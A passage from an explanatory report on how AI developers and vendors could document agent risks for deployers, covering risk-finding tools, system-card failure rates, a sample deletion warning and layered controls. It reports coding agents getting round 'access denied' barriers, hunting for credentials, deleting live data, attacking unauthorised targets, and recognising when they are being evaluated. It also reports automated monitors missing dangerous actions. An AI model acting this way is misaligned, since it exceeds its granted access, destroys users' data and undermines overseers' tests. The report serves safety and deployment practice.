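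2. GPT-4o rewrites the risks from the closest matches in a standard form, such as "violates privacy rights by disclosing sensitive personal data", and drops those that don't fit the model.
3. The tool generates four likely uses of the model and links each risk to the uses it affects.
4. It takes remedies from the same cards and links them to the risks.
5. It ranks a risk higher if it affects more uses or has already caused a recorded incident.

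To test the first two steps, the researchers entered descriptions of popular models into the tool and compared its suggestions with the risks listed in those models' own cards. Drawing on ten similar cards, the tool recovered 75% of the listed risks, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The researchers checked the suggestions for ten popular models by hand and judged most of the extra ones relevant. For one Google language model, for example, the tool added hallucination, which was missing from the original card. But extra warnings make each warning less informative, as they do in long system cards.

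In one user study, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to the original card. On a five-point scale, they rated the report 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce risks, compared with 3.08 for the card. In a second study, 115 people chose between two similar models for a media company. Developers and designers justified their choices better after reading the RiskRAG report. Media professionals, who were probably the most like ordinary deployers, also improved, but the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

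People's confidence fell after they read either kind of report. It fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference between the reports wasn't statistically significant. Lower confidence may be healthy in someone choosing a model for a risky job, but the researchers had picked models of similar quality, so there was no right answer. The study therefore shows that people reasoned more carefully, but it can't show whether they chose better.

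RiskLens, by Tang and colleagues, starts from the product instead of the model. It holds 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products, and describes each by eight features, such as the technology, the setting and the users. For a new product, it ranks the incidents by how well their features and wording match the product's, then generates scenarios and suggests precautions. For a digital wallet, it returned an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, while a simpler search for similar wording returned a dispute about training images.

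GPT-4o judged the suggestion from RiskLens more relevant than the one from the simpler search in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking, which weakens this result. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons. Twenty-one people familiar with AI rated their own risk plans higher after using the tool, but the study had no control group.

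Neither team tested whether the failures on its lists later happened. Researchers could test RiskLens by giving it only the incidents known when a product launched and checking whether it ranked the product's later failure near the top. RiskLens might have returned the Replit deletion as a match for someone setting up a coding agent in early 2026, which would have been a good warning. But incident records seldom include how many uses went well, so tools of this kind can help predict what type of failure will happen but not how often.

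### Forecasts and observed rates

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their deployment simulation forecasts in system cards, along with how accurate those forecasts turned out to be. The accuracy figures are as important as the forecasts, since the worst forecast Williams and colleagues made was off by a factor of 21. If a developer's past forecasts had usually been within a factor of two, a deployer who read "3 in 10,000" could plan for 1.5 to 6 in 10,000.

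OpenAI has taken the first step for its own coding agents by publishing the counts of serious flags that its safety overview left out. The full system card for GPT-6 Astra lists 34 in 54,218 simulated tasks for Astra, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about one in 740. A serious flag means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. With 34 flags, Astra's underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.04% to 0.09%.

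Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though total flags roughly halved. For a company in PocketOS's position, that is probably the most important result in the comparison, and the total alone would have hidden it. OpenAI also cautions that the tasks came from its own staff, so the results reflect internal use more than customer use. None of the six entries in the card's change log up to September 29 adds a rate observed after release.

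### Results by condition

The Astra card also shows how much one setting can matter. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
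| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy is OpenAI's default for users, but a vendor that writes its own instructions could omit it. That vendor could learn from this table that leaving the policy out matters a great deal with Sol and much less with Astra. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work. The table also doesn't give the number of runs, which a reader would need to judge how reassuring 0.0% is.

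Another test comes close to measuring what would have helped PocketOS, which is how often an agent tries to get around a barrier when it meets one. Each run began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest effort setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. Even so, a deployer whose agent often meets barriers might see such attempts routinely.

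Deployers control the wording of their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks in this test, but the remaining rate would still be too high for a company that runs thousands of tasks.

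Published rates should also include the model's effort setting. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, while the card gives 55.4% at maximum effort. The results should include task length as well, since Jha and colleagues found that harmful runs were longer than harmless ones.

### Notices that reach the deployer

Anthropic has published everything needed for a good short warning about auto mode, its automated check on what Claude Code does, but the information is split between two places. The product notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, tells users that the check may let risky actions through if the user's intent is ambiguous or if Claude doesn't know enough about the user's systems. It recommends working in an isolated environment. The notice therefore covers the type of failure, the conditions for it and a remedy,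 but not how often it happens, which is published separately.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post for engineers, reports that the check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Adding a sentence with this result to the product notice would have passed all four tests.

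Products built on other companies' models need cards of their own. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want an "agent card" that lists an agent's tools, how much it can do without approval, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. For PocketOS, supplying that evidence would have meant checking what the token in the unrelated file could do. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes also writing deployment rules in a form that software can read. The software could then enforce a rule against deleting live data, even if nobody at the company had opened the card.

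Dated changes help only if the people affected find out about them. Astra's card has listed 64.7 for the test for clinicians since OpenAI corrected the model's health scores. The launch post lists 63.4, presumably the uncorrected figure. The difference is small, but it shows that readers of one document can miss a correction made in another. A vendor could instead message the customers who use the affected feature. It would have to limit these messages to changes that alter a recommended setting or greatly alter a failure rate, or customers would soon ignore them.

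### A running record of hazards

Software companies already give security flaws public identification numbers so customers can check whether a version contains a known flaw. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose doing the same for AI safety hazards in a "Hazard-Aware System Card". The card would list each known hazard, its probability, and the safeguards against it, along with what changed between versions.

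The paper illustrates this with an invented health chatbot. Users discover that it gives dangerous medical advice if they frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard a number, ASH-2025-0142, then updates a separate safety check and the chatbot's instructions. Version 1.3 of the card records the hazard, the fix and the affected parts. A clinic still using version 1.2 could then see what it was missing.

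The proposed card would be readable by software and generated largely automatically whenever a company builds a new version. A deployer's system could then block the launch of a product with an unresolved hazard. Companies would issue their own hazard numbers until a central body existed, which the researchers admit could cause duplicates and confusion. The example is fictional, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies would keep such a record honestly or whether deployers would use it.

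The Astra card is a partial real example because it includes the result of a test prompted by an incident with earlier models. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, those models behaved badly while attempting very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test from similar exercises and planted an extra target that the model wasn't supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did.

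The UK institute's exercises made clear that the result doesn't show Astra will respect every boundary. The card's change log also differs from the proposal, because it mostly records edits to the document. A deployer can learn from it when OpenAI revised a section, but not which product version contains the fix for a particular hazard.

### A half-page warning about deleted data

Here is what a product vendor could publish about destructive actions by its coding agent. Every name and figure in the table is illustrative.

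| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Example Editor 4.2, running Model M (October 1 snapshot) |
| Failure | The agent deletes or overwrites data that the user wanted to keep, including databases and their backups. |
| Measured rate | 24 of 120,000 sessions with write access to live data, or 2 in 10,000 (plausible range 1.3 to 3.0). The count comes from support requests, so it misses some deletions. |
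| Forecast before release | 3 in 10,000 |
| Effect of errors | 18 of 6,000 sessions with a login or permission error (30 in 10,000); 6 of 114,000 sessions without one (0.5 in 10,000) |
| Effect of length | 14 of 20,000 sessions over two hours (7 in 10,000); 10 of 100,000 shorter sessions (1 in 10,000) |
| Permissions | Give the agent read-only access to live data. Remove all other keys from folders it can read. |
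| Backups | Keep a daily copy with another provider, under a login the agent can't use. Practise restoring it every month. |
| Dates | Sessions from October 5 to November 4, 2026. Published November 10. Next update December 10, or sooner if the model changes. |

Suppose a startup expects 2,500 sessions a year in which the agent can write to live data. At the overall rate, it should expect 0.5 deletions a year, which means about a 39% chance of at least one. But if its old scripts and expired passwords cause errors in a fifth of sessions, it can do better by multiplying the number of sessions of each kind, $n_j$, by the rate for that kind, $r_j$:

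$$\sum_j n_j r_j = 500 \times 0.003 + 2{,}000 \times 0.00005 = 1.6$$

The startup should now expect 1.6 deletions a year, with about an 80% chance of at least one. That would probably justify spending an afternoon changing permissions.

This entry would have helped PocketOS if its founder had acted on it. Its advice on backups would have worked even though the vendor couldn't have known how Railway stored them.

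### Thin data, gaming and secrecy

Deployers differ too much for one rate to fit them all. Separate rates for different conditions help, but there soon isn't enough data for each one. Three permission levels, four sets of tools and three task lengths make 36 combinations, so the 24 deletions in the example would average fewer than one per combination. A vendor would have to choose the one or two conditions that matter most and admit that it can't measure the rest.

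Companies can also choose figures that flatter them. If Example Editor had two million sessions in total, most without access to live data, the vendor could report the same 24 deletions as 0.12 per 10,000 sessions. Anthropic's engineering post shows how much the choice of cases matters. Auto mode missed 17% of the real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. Anthropic drew attention to the 17% and called it "the honest number", but another company might have advertised the lower figure.

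A developer can also train a model to do well on a known test. OpenAI made this harder by building some of Astra's tests after training had finished, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. When the safety organisation Apollo Research ran Astra at maximum effort, about half of the samples included a mention of being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its trials were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Rates from real use are harder to game, but the company still controls the logs, so an outside auditor would need access to them.

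Detailed failure data might help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend publishing the hazards and test methods but not working attacks or exact filter settings. They argue that openness made open-source software safer by helping people find and fix flaws faster. The analogy is reasonable, although a model's tendency often lacks the definite fix that a software flaw usually has. The danger is small for accidental deletions, because an attacker gains little from knowing that agents make more mistakes after a login error.

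Competition is probably a bigger obstacle. The first vendor to publish a deletion rate would look worse than competitors that published nothing, even if its product was safer. Competitors could also learn from the number of sessions how much customers use the product. The vendor could round that number, but it can't do much about looking worse unless customers start asking every vendor for its deletion rate.

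### Removing the hazard

Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to warning people about it. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, ranks elimination first, followed by substitution with something safer, engineering controls, and finally administrative controls and protective equipment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies a similar order to AI, with safe design first, then protective guards, then information for users.

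At PocketOS, eliminating the hazard would have meant giving the agent no route to production credentials. The recovery period that Railway later extended to API deletions is an engineering control. Neither measure depends on anyone reading a system card. Similarly, software that looks up every citation before a lawyer files could catch invented cases even if the lawyer believed that AI never makes mistakes.

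Switching models can be a form of substitution. In OpenAI's computer-use safety test, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. Adding Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, cut Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. A deployer who couldn't switch models could have got most of the benefit by adding Auto-review to Sol.

Asking a person to confirm each action can fail to stop dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

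The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so combining their reviews with auto mode would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result, and people may be more careful with their own code than in a paid test. But real users approve 97% of requests, which is consistent with many of them clicking without reading. A confirmation step is likely to work better if it appears only for rare and serious actions.

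Good records still help engineers decide which controls to build. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, including deleted code branches and attempts to change a production database. In one entry, an agent hit a login error and searched settings files for other keys, much as the PocketOS agent did. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this behavior. Users who had never seen the log therefore benefited from it, although auto mode doesn't cover an agent running in another company's editor.

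Some failures, such as a brief that misdescribes a real case or a chatbot that misstates housing law, have no simple control. Someone has to review such output, and an error rate would help them decide how thoroughly.

Developers should also document how their controls fail. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had missed, the check had usually identified the danger but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. A deployer who knows this can word requests more precisely. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Its testers caught few dangerous commands after 50 requests, so a deployer who follows that advice should first restrict the agent's access until only a handful of actions need review.
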